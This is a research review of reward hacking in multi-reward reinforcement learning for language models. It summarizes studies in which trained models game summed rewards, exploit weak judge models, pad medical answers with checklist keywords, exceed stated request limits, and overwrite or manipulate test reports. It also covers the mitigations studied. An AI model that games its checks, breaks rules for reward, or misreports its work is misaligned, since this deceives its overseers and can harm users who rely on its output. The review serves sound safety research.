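Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to solve mathematics problems, using three components that range from 0 to 1. Accuracy is 1 if the final answer is correct. Format is 1 if the response consists of a reasoning block followed by an answer block. Length is 1 for a response of up to 2,800 tokens and falls to 0 at 3,000 tokens, the most the model could write. With equal weights, some possible responses score as follows:

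| Response | Accuracy | Format | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and tidy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Correct, but without the required blocks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, but tidy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, and without the required blocks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two responses in the middle have the same total, although only one solves the problem. Yuan and colleagues call this profile aliasing. As with the two delivery robots that both averaged 7.5, the total doesn't show which kind of response earned it. This loss of information also affects what the model learns during training.

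### How GRPO uses the total

The main training algorithm in all of these studies is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the methods that compare a group of responses to the same prompt. If response j has total Rⱼ, its advantage is

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of the group's totals) / standard deviation of the group's totals

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the return and compares each response's return with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

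Suppose a group contains one correct answer without the required blocks, two tidy wrong answers, and one untidy wrong answer. Their totals are 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the first three each have an advantage of 0.58 and the last has −1.73. Because two of the first three are tidy wrong answers, training pushes the model harder towards those than towards the correct one.

### Five steps of training

Yuan and colleagues recorded this happening in a run with equal weights:

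| | Step 35 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.258 | 0.090 |
| Format and length combined (maximum 2) | 1.187 | 1.883 |
| Total | 1.445 | 1.973 |

The total rose by more than a third while accuracy fell by almost two-thirds. The model had started to write short, tidy responses that were usually wrong.

Such a model has trouble recovering. If every response in a group is wrong, the accuracy scores are all equal and cancel out of the advantage, so only format and length affect what the model learns. Yuan and colleagues used groups of eight. If each response has a 25.8% chance of being correct, about 9% of groups contain no correct response. If the chance is 9.0%, 47% of groups contain none. Since some problems are harder than others, the true shares are probably higher.

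They then tested the trained models on three sets of competition problems (MATH-500, AMC and AIME). For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the average scores out of 100 were:

| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

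Fixed weights give a higher average than adaptive weights, which change during training, but lower accuracy. With fixed weights, the model's accuracy fell 18 points from its starting level. On AIME, the hardest set, it fell from 26.0 to 6.8.

Each trained model's format and length scores are almost equal. Yuan and colleagues explain that on hard problems, a model often reaches the token limit before it finishes its reasoning and closes the required blocks, which lowers both scores. The two components therefore largely measure the same thing, so equal weights made finishing within the limit count about twice as much as answering correctly.

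The same fixed weights helped a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B. Its accuracy rose from 8.49 to 15.87, compared with 18.60 under adaptive weights. Its format and length scores rose too, so a plain sum can improve every component.

These are single training runs, and only 30 different problems come from AIME. When Yuan and colleagues varied the settings of the adaptive method for Qwen3-4B, its AIME accuracy ranged from 20.0 to 33.3. Its average accuracy stayed between 54.5 and 60.7, far above the 37.5 for fixed weights. With two settings, however, the average was slightly below that of the untrained model.

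A similar pattern appeared when models had to answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, training Llama-3.1-8B with equal reward weights raised its citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. One response cited a document that contained the answer, Rob Davies, but described a government department and never named him.

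When the components were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, fixed and adaptive weights gave nearly the same results (78.9 and 79.5 on average for Qwen3-4B). A single learned model graded all three, and the scores tended to rise together. The total is much less misleading when an agent can't easily raise one component without raising the others.

### When does training favour the easier component?

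Li and colleagues proved that a plain sum can lead training away from the harder component even if the model starts out good at it. Their proof concerns a simplified model with one prompt and two components, each scored 0 or 1. The primary component, such as correctness, is what the designer mainly wants. The auxiliary component, such as brevity, is an extra. The policy chooses among three behaviours:

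- The first earns neither component.
- The auxiliary behaviour always earns the auxiliary component, and also earns the primary one with probability η.
- The primary behaviour earns both components with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary component alone with probability ρ, or nothing.

They call η the compatibility of the components and ρ the primary success rate. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the expected scores are:

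| | Auxiliary behaviour | Primary behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Primary component | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Auxiliary component | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Plain sum | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The auxiliary behaviour has an expected advantage of 0.09 in reward (this is a difference between average totals, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation). In general, the difference is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)[f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)]

where f is the aggregation rule, so the last factor is the value of earning one component instead of none. Both behaviours earn everything with probability η. In the remaining cases, the auxiliary behaviour always earns one component, while the primary behaviour fails with probability 1 − ρ.

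The theorem says that GRPO then drives the probability of the auxiliary behaviour towards 1 from any starting policy. In the example, the model would give up a 91% chance of solving the problem for a 10% chance. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The aggregation rule is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two components' scores doesn't change the total.
- The total never falls when a component rises, and one success scores higher than none.
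- Both η and ρ are below 1.
- Each update equals its expected value, so there is no sampling noise, and nothing holds the policy close to the original model.

The theorem describes the limit as training continues forever. A simulated policy that started out choosing the primary behaviour 45% of the time and the auxiliary one 5% of the time needed 10,235 updates to reach the point where it chose the auxiliary behaviour 99% of the time. Under other conditions it needed about a million, so a real run may well stop before reaching that point. The model also keeps η fixed, whereas a real language model may learn to write short, correct solutions more often.

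Favouring the auxiliary behaviour is not always reward hacking. In this example, it is the better choice if the designer really values both components equally. It becomes the worse choice when ρw_P is greater than w_A, where w_P and w_A are the values the designer places on the two components. With ρ = 0.9, this happens when brevity is worth less than nine-tenths as much as correctness.

### Short answers and negative answers

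Li and colleagues then trained real language models on mathematics problems with one of two auxiliary rewards. The first was their reward for responses under 200 tokens. The second gave a point for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have one, to imitate a faulty grader. They measured pass@4, the share of new problems for which at least one of four sampled responses is correct. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

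| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Negative answers: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Each component normalised | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Minimum of the two components | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
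| Gate on correctness | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the plain sum and the brevity reward, the model learned to write only a guess, about nine tokens long. Its pass@4 still rose during training, to 0.220, but the sum prevented most of the possible improvement. With the reward for negative answers, the sum made the model worse than before training, and every final answer was negative.

The plain sum also hurt performance in programming. Li and colleagues rewarded programs that passed all their tests and, separately, programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. Qwen3-4B learned to write programs that exit at once, and its pass@4 fell from 0.459 to 0.108. With a limit of 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can meet, pass@4 still fell, but only to 0.350.

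### Checklists that let one item make up for another

A checklist can contain dozens of criteria, so a model has many more ways to replace an important one with easy ones. Suppose a medical checklist has 20 criteria worth 5 points each. One response tells a parent to seek urgent care and meets nine other criteria, so it scores 50. Another leaves out that advice but meets 12 other criteria, so it scores 60.

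*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how this affects medical advice. The study trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO. A language-model judge checked each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. The study then scored the model in two ways on HealthBench, a collection of medical test conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, the same kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. The study kept these criteria out of training.

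Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, the model wrote about four times as much. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. In another response, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

The study also found a way to spot the problem before training. It edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed:

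| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Rephrase the answer without changing its meaning | about +1 |
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Deleting the key advice changed the score no more than rephrasing did, while just naming an item raised it by 7.3 points. A model trained on this reward therefore earns far more reward by adding names than by keeping the advice.

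A language model, not a clinician, scored appropriateness. However, two judge models that saw no checklist also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the comparisons where they picked a winner. Appropriateness fell less in science and dialogue than in medicine, and it rose by 16 points in writing, which the study could not fully explain.

### Changing the weights

The simplest remedy is to give the important component a larger fixed weight. Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 37.5 to 45.9, still 10 points below the untrained model's. With these weights, a correct answer that fails on both format and length scores 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that satisfies both.

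An even smaller weight on the auxiliary component may not help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If none of the eight responses in a group is correct and two are short, the short ones have an advantage of 1.73 whether brevity adds 1 point or 0.01, because the weight cancels out. Li and colleagues found that no fixed weight was reliable. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter model resisted the reward for negative answers, but the 1.7-billion-parameter version gave negative answers almost every time.

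Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training. For each component i, they keep a running average μᵢ, a standard deviation σᵢ and a recent change Δᵢ, and calculate a priority

Uᵢ = softplus(k_s(μ̄ − μᵢ)) × (1 + λσᵢ / (μᵢ + ε)) × softplus(−k_pΔᵢ)

Here μ̄ is the average of the μᵢ, and k_s, k_p and λ are settings. Softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) keeps each factor positive, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The three factors are large for components that lag behind the others, vary a lot, or have stopped improving. The weights are proportional to the priorities and add up to the number of components.

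For example, suppose accuracy averages 0.2, format and length both average 0.95, and none of them is changing. If each score is 0 or 1, the settings for mathematics (k_s = k_p = 5 and λ = 1) give accuracy a weight of 2.78 and the other two 0.11 each. A wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements then scores 0.22, while a correct answer within the length limit scores 2.89 even without the required blocks.

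Adaptive weighting works when the important component is also the one that lags. A safety component often starts near its maximum, because most responses are harmless. If safety took the place of format in this example, its weight would fall to 0.11, although one response in 20 would still be unsafe. Designers can favor a component by multiplying its priority by a constant, but they then have to choose the constant. Yuan and colleagues warn that adaptive weighting does not replace safety constraints, and they have not tested it on safety training.

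### Normalising each component

Another remedy is to compare the responses on each component before adding the results:

Aⱼ = Σᵢ (rᵢⱼ − mean of component i) / standard deviation of component i

where rᵢⱼ is response j's score on component i. A method called MO-GRPO does this. In the earlier group of four, it gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.73 and each tidy wrong answer 0.42, where GRPO gave all three 0.58. This breaks the tie because success on accuracy is rarer in the group than success on format. But the two wrong answers together still count for more than the correct one, and if no response is correct, accuracy has no effect at all.

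In Li and colleagues' experiments, MO-GRPO did no better than the plain sum. In their simplified model, it could keep the primary behaviour when the two components were compatible often enough, but this result did not hold on the brevity task.

In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a related method called GDPO reached an accuracy of 52.5 with equal weights, compared with 37.5 for GRPO. Combining GDPO with adaptive weights raised its accuracy to 57.2. PPO reached 54.3 with the same equal weights and without normalising each component. So the damage depends on the training algorithm as well as on the sum, and it is hard to tell how much normalising each component helped.

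### Gating on the primary component

A gate gives credit for the auxiliary component only if the response also earns the primary one. Li and colleagues use the rule

R = R_P(1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

where R_P and R_A are the primary and auxiliary scores and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0 whether it is short or long, a long correct answer scores 0.5, and a short correct answer scores 1. They prove that in their simplified model, GRPO then settles on the primary behaviour from any starting policy, provided that ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

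On the brevity task, the gate raised Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from 0.220 to 0.581, compared with 0.634 for training on correctness alone. The gated model's responses were 44% shorter than the correctness-only model's. In the programming test with the 3-millisecond reward, the gated model reached 0.585, close to the 0.593 for correctness alone.

The gate requires designers to choose a primary component. If they are unsure, Li and colleagues suggest training a copy of the model on each component alone for 300 steps and choosing the component that changes the model's responses least. They reason that exploiting a loophole usually takes the model far from its normal behaviour. The method picked correctness in every test, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't prove a component is trustworthy. The method also doesn't help when several components deserve priority.

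If safety is the gate and a refusal counts as safe but unhelpful, the rule with λ = 1 always gives a refusal 0.5. A model that can't yet give safe, helpful answers may therefore learn to refuse everything, like the agents that kept within their cost limits by hardly moving. When every response in a group fails the gate, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate with several essential criteria for a model that answers questions about images. The reward is 0 if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise, it is the weighted sum of the scores on all the criteria.

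The method also rescales each criterion's scores within the group, so scores of 0.90 and 0.99 can become 0.5 and 1. Because the gate uses the rescaled scores, the same response can pass in one group and fail in another. Across 15 tests, the method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more than training on the final answer alone. But it also added detailed criteria and a new way of grading them, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

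### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping a checklist's criteria and giving credit only when a response meets every criterion in a group. In the example with 20 criteria, suppose the urgent-care criterion belongs to a group of four. A response that meets only the other three would get 0 points for the group instead of 15. The model therefore gains little from meeting an easy criterion if it usually fails another in the same group, but it gains all 20 points when it meets the last missing one.

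The study's full method, ProRubric, uses a language model to rewrite each checklist as two to five broad requirements. Each requirement includes a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that removes all its credit. The study compared this with several other changes, each averaged over three training runs:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
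| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with triple weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Original criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Making the responses 42% shorter had almost no effect, and neither did using larger weights. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A version of ProRubric that allowed partial credit within each requirement scored 36.3, so all-or-nothing scoring was not essential. None of the successful versions scores each criterion separately and then adds up the scores.

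None of them came close to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up its two to five requirements, so a response can fail one and make up the points on others. Merging everything into a single requirement prevents this, but in about two-thirds of the training groups, all the responses then got the same score, so the model had nothing to learn from those groups.

Requiring all the components together also backfires if one of them is optional. In Li and colleagues' brevity experiment, taking the minimum of the two scores gave a correct 250-token solution no more credit than a wrong one, and the model learned to guess in nine tokens, just as it did with the plain sum. A joint requirement therefore suits criteria that a good response must meet, such as recognising an emergency and saying what to do about it, while a gate suits a bonus such as brevity.

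### Detecting the problem and preventing it

If the developer had logged the components, they would have seen accuracy fall between steps 35 and 40, while the total was rising quickly. They could then have stopped and gone back to an earlier version of the model. But logging doesn't change what the model learns, so training that version further on the same summed reward would probably have led to the same result. Preventing the fall requires a different way of combining the components or a different training algorithm.

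Counting how many responses get each combination of scores also helps. At step 40, the format and length scores together were only 0.117 below their maximum, and 9.0% of responses were correct. If the length score is treated as all-or-nothing, at least 79% of responses must have been wrong but correctly formatted and within the length limit. Yuan and colleagues tracked this share directly, which shows that the model was repeating one shortcut rather than failing in many different ways.

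Developers still need the separate scores after they change the rule. With adaptive weights, the same response can get a different total at step 100 than at step 200, so developers can't tell from the totals whether the model improved. A developer who chose between finished models by average score would have picked the version of Qwen3-4B with 37.5% accuracy over the one with 60.7%.

In the medical study, logging coverage would not have revealed the decline, because coverage rose throughout. The decline appeared only in scores on the held-out physicians' criteria, since the training checklist had no penalty for burying urgent advice in a long answer.

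## Can every part score well while the policy breaks a safety requirement?

A policy can score well on every reward component and still break a safety requirement if a grader scores the behaviour too highly or if no component covers the requirement. Running more rollouts through the same graders won't reveal either problem.

### Why the training grader is a poor auditor

A grader's mistakes become more common during training, because training reinforces whatever the grader rewards. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe advice in 20% of its answers. A judge model flags most of the unsafe answers but passes the one in ten that end with a disclaimer. It therefore marks 82% of all answers as safe, close to the true figure of 80%. Training then rewards the disclaimers until the chatbot adds one to every answer. The advice is still unsafe 20% of the time, but the judge now marks every answer as safe.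 An audit that uses the same judge will repeat the mistake, however many answers it covers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. Each question had its own checklist, and a judge model decided which criteria an answer met. In each field, they trained the model once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping everything else the same.

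A panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same checklists. The panel took no part in training, so the policy could not have learned the panel's particular mistakes. The answers, criteria and weights are identical, so any difference between the panel's scores and the training judge's comes from the grading.

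Their main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not 25 training steps earlier.

| | Weak judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medicine | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
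| Exploitation rate | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the model's apparent new progress. The rejected share also rose for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting near 39% and increasing by about 25 points, so a more capable policy did not solve the problem.

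The model trained with the weak judge also declined on the HealthBench medical conversations, where its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop training earlier.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of them, a criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but made a different claim. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions. A second judge may therefore make some of the same kinds of mistakes as the first, even if it makes fewer of them.

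They also compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail decisions in each field, measuring agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100. The panel members and the strong judge scored between 79 and 82. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, about 4 to 6 points lower than the strong judge. The graded answers came from older models that had not trained against any of the judges. A modest difference in accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore become large once a policy starts to learn from the judge's errors.

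### When an extra component makes things worse

Adding a reward component to cover a weakness can backfire if the component's grader is unreliable. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three rewards for training models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword check for visual evidence and penalties for describing things that were not in the image.

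A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results but supplied none of the rewards in these safety experiments. For a policy with 2 billion parameters, it classified the following shares of responses as reward hacking:

| Training reward | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Form and answer keywords | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Form, answer keywords and evidence keywords | 27.7% | 36.7% |

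The answer keywords helped, but the evidence keywords undid part of the improvement. A policy can satisfy a keyword check by naming plausible objects whether or not they appear in the image. Yao and colleagues report that using a judge model to check meaning instead of keywords reduced reward hacking.

Larger policies did better, but even a 32-billion-parameter policy trained with the worst reward, which scored only form, gave worse responses than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. The policy's refusals would have looked like a success if judged by its training reward, although many of the questions were harmless.

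### Grading every answer twice

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the current policy on prompts from a separate benchmark every 20 training steps and had both the training judge and a second judge grade each response. They call the score from the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the proxy, and the score from the second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gold. Claude costs about 20 times as much to use, so they kept it for evaluation.

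They track the difference between the two scores, called the proxy–gold gap, and the overclaim fraction, which is the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. The opposite error, underclaim, is the share that only the stronger judge accepts. If every criterion counts equally, the criteria that both judges accept cancel out, so

gap = overclaim − underclaim

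At step 600 of a medical run with Qwen3-8B, the criteria divided as follows:

| | Stronger judge accepts | Stronger judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge accepts | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| Training judge rejects | 2.5% | 9.8% |

The gap is 41.5 − 2.5 = 39 points. The stronger judge rejected almost half of what the training judge accepted. The overclaim fraction is worth reporting separately because opposite errors can cancel out in the gap. If a judge wrongly accepted 20% of the criteria and wrongly rejected another 20%, the gap would be zero.

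Early in the medical run, both judges' scores rose. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising, reaching 72%. The gap between these weighted scores widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Later in the two runs, the average reward on the training prompts was 98% and 95%.

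Yang and colleagues use the direction of the two curves as their evidence. They don't interpret the size of the gap because, as they stress, the stronger judge is not ground truth. A strict judge and a lenient one will give different scores even to a policy that exploits neither. A judge that always scores 10 points too low shifts its whole curve down without changing whether the curve rises or falls.

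This argument fails if the judge's errors change as the policy changes. For example, if the stronger judge scored long answers too low, its score would fall as the answers grew longer, even if their quality stayed the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this and also examined the responses. Late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. That supports their interpretation, although almost all the results come from one training run per setting.

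The test is better at showing when a policy starts to go wrong than at certifying that it is safe. Checking a requirement such as "gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers" requires the true rate, which can't be determined from a second judge's scores until someone has measured how often that judge is wrong about the finished policy's answers.

Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random part of each checklist at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always earn a reward. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Overclaim fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science, so most of it remained. A designer may not want to leave out a safety criterion at random. Yang and colleagues suggest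 exempting criteria that must always apply, but they did not test this.

Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that needs no second judge during training. They have the policy write answers with the checklist in its prompt, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the checklist. The two probabilities get closer as the policy learns to follow the checklist. Across the four runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the measure is based on the checklist, so it can't show whether the policy breaks a requirement that the checklist leaves out.

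### When the checklist leaves something out

Even a perfect grader can only apply the criteria it has. To separate this problem from grading errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

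Without the checklists, the judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The checklists gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Nobody can list every way an answer might mislead, whereas the facts it should contain are easy to list. The model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

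The name of a component can be misleading. The safety criteria, which made up 8.4% of the weight, gave credit for disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. The share of this credit that the model earned more than doubled, from 25.6% to 60.4%, while its safety rating fell slightly. Reporting the disclaimer score as a safety score would therefore have wrongly shown a large improvement in safety.

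The results support the conclusion that adding many more disclaimers did not make the answers noticeably safer. The fall in the safety rating is too small to show that training made the answers dangerous. On HealthBench questions, the rating hardly changed (5.11 before training and 5.14 after).

The judges' instructions also affected the comparison. When they worked without a checklist, their instructions were to pay special attention to false claims and to rate conciseness, so they had more reason to mark down long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the checklists' weights and the lower quality as a correlation. They suggest changing the weights or adding criteria about what to avoid, which would test whether the weights are the cause.

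### A score hidden from the agent

Reinforcement-learning researchers were studying requirements missing from the reward well before language models were trained on checklists. In 2017, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which introduced eight small grid environments. Each has a reward and a performance function, and only the reward is shown to the agent. In four of the environments the two differ, so the performance function is a held-out measure of what the designer wanted.

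In one environment, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly. The performance function also subtracts points if the agent pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't move it back. In another, the agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for each one that looks watered. It can also step onto a square that makes every tomato look watered, but the performance function counts only the tomatoes that are actually watered.

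A third environment has a supervisor who is sometimes absent. The agent loses reward for taking a forbidden shortcut only when the supervisor is present, but the performance function always subtracts points for it. Leike and colleagues tested two standard agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the environments satisfactorily.

A poor result in the box environment reflects a problem with the reward more than with the agent, because the agent had no way to learn that the box mattered. The result is still important to an analyst, since a policy in real use would do the same damage. But it doesn't show whether an agent would break a clearly stated rule.

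### Tasks in which breaking a stated rule pays

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) puts the rules in the agent's instructions. In one type of task, a language model has to complete a set of computing jobs, either locally or by sending requests to an external service. The instructions limit the total number of requests, and requests from every account count toward the limit. The tools don't enforce it, so the agent can exceed it and finish more jobs.

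The reward measures the completed work correctly, so this is not a grading error. The reward just has no component for the limit. Before using a task, Shen checks that it has two properties:

1. The agent can complete it without breaking a rule. A program demonstrates this by carrying out such a run with the agent's own tools.
2. At least one run that breaks a rule earns more than every run that doesn't.

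The second property is harder to establish, because nobody can try every compliant run in a large task. Where the exact maximum is unavailable, Shen calculates an upper bound U by ignoring some of the task's other restrictions. For the computing jobs, the calculation ignores which jobs depend on others and how much each account can handle, but keeps the deadline and the request limit. Removing restrictions can only raise the best possible score, so the real maximum, V_c, can't be above U. The program then carries out a run that breaks a rule and checks that its reward, V_violation, is higher:

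V_c ≤ U < V_violation

In one billing task, for example, the best compliant run earns a reward of 0.87, while a run that uses the external service without permission and submits outdated test evidence earns 0.91. Both runs complete all the work.

A program uses the same bound to classify the trained agent's rollouts. It reads the full history of each one, so an agent can't erase a violation by returning to a permitted state. Any rollout that breaks a rule counts as a violation, and if it also earns more than U, it counts as a certified profitable violation. No judge model interprets the agent's actions, so the agent can't raise its score by misleading one.

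### Better work and more violations

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B on a mixture in which a quarter of the tasks had such a conflict. In the rest, the agent had enough permission to do the work without breaking a rule. After 128 updates, 97.9% of its attempts (47 of 48) at new computing tasks with a restricted number of requests were certified profitable violations, as were 83.3% of its attempts at resource-allocation tasks. After less training on the same mixture, the rates had been 18.8% and 25.0%, so an early test would have greatly underestimated the problem.

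With full permission, the same policy achieved a perfect average score for real work on the computing tasks. The agent would therefore have looked excellent in a test of only these ordinary tasks. The violations appear only when the analyst both restricts the permission and checks the history of requests.

In a different type of task, the agent had to repair software and publish test reports. The reward depended on the reports, so it was easy to manipulate. After training, the agent broke the rules in all 48 attempts, compared with one before training. Its reported scores came close to the maximum, but its real repair score fell from 0.926 to 0.208, even with broader permission. An independent check of the software would detect this failure, but not the excess requests in the computing tasks, where the extra work was genuine.

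Sometimes a violation is visible in neither the reward nor the finished work. In one run, an agent repaired every component, ran the required checks and then replaced the passing reports with its own. The new reports were true, but the rules required the checks to generate them, and only the record of the agent's actions showed the replacement.

### How large must a penalty be?

The obvious remedy is to add the missing requirement to the reward. Let V_c be the highest reward for a compliant run, V_s the highest for a run that breaks a rule, and λ a fixed penalty for any run with a violation. The penalty leaves V_c unchanged and lowers V_s to V_s − λ. Compliance is therefore the best strategy when

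V_c > V_s − λ, or λ > V_s − V_c

If the penalty exactly equals the difference between what violation and compliance earn, the two strategies tie. In the billing task, a violation can earn at least 0.91 and compliance at most 0.87, so a penalty of 0.03 would leave the violation ahead. Shen used a penalty of 1.

This calculation assumes that the program detects every violation. If it detects a given violation with probability q, the average penalty is qλ, so λ must be greater than (V_s − V_c) / q. When V_s − V_c is 0.04, a penalty of 1 is too small if the program detects fewer than 4% of such violations. If the agent finds a kind of violation that the program never detects, no penalty is large enough.

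A single penalty for the whole run also doesn't increase if the agent breaks more rules after the first. An analyst should therefore count the violations in each run and record how serious they were.

The inequality identifies the best strategy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Shen compared three policies on computing tasks with limited permission, then extended the permission without changing the tasks:

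| | Untrained | Trained on task reward | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Certified profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Task completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Real work, limited permission | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Real work, extended permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The penalty nearly eliminated violations without making the agent idle. The agent did slightly more work than the untrained model within the limit and much more once it had permission. The drop from 0.908 to 0.689 came mainly from following the rule, because some of the extra work had depended on breaking it.

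Adding the penalty later was less effective. Shen continued training a policy that had already learned to break the rules. After further training on the task reward alone, the policy broke a rule in 44 of 48 runs, and with the penalty added it still did so in 34.

### Do agents learn to follow other rules?

The penalty relies on the same kind of check as the evaluation, so the strongest test uses rules that the agent did not train on. Shen tested policies trained on computing and resource tasks on a release process whose requirements change partway through. After the agent gets a passing test report, the owner changes the test rules, and a later review replaces the approval conditions. The agent must get a new report and a new approval before it publishes, even though the product is already correct.

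On 32 new tasks with two attempts each, the policy trained on task reward completed 53.1% of its runs without a violation, compared with 89.1% for the policy trained with the penalty. Both policies did all the required work in every run, so a score for finished work could not have distinguished them. The untrained model's rate was 67.2%. About 14 points of the 36-point difference are therefore there because training on task reward made the model worse, and the other 22 are an improvement over the untrained model.

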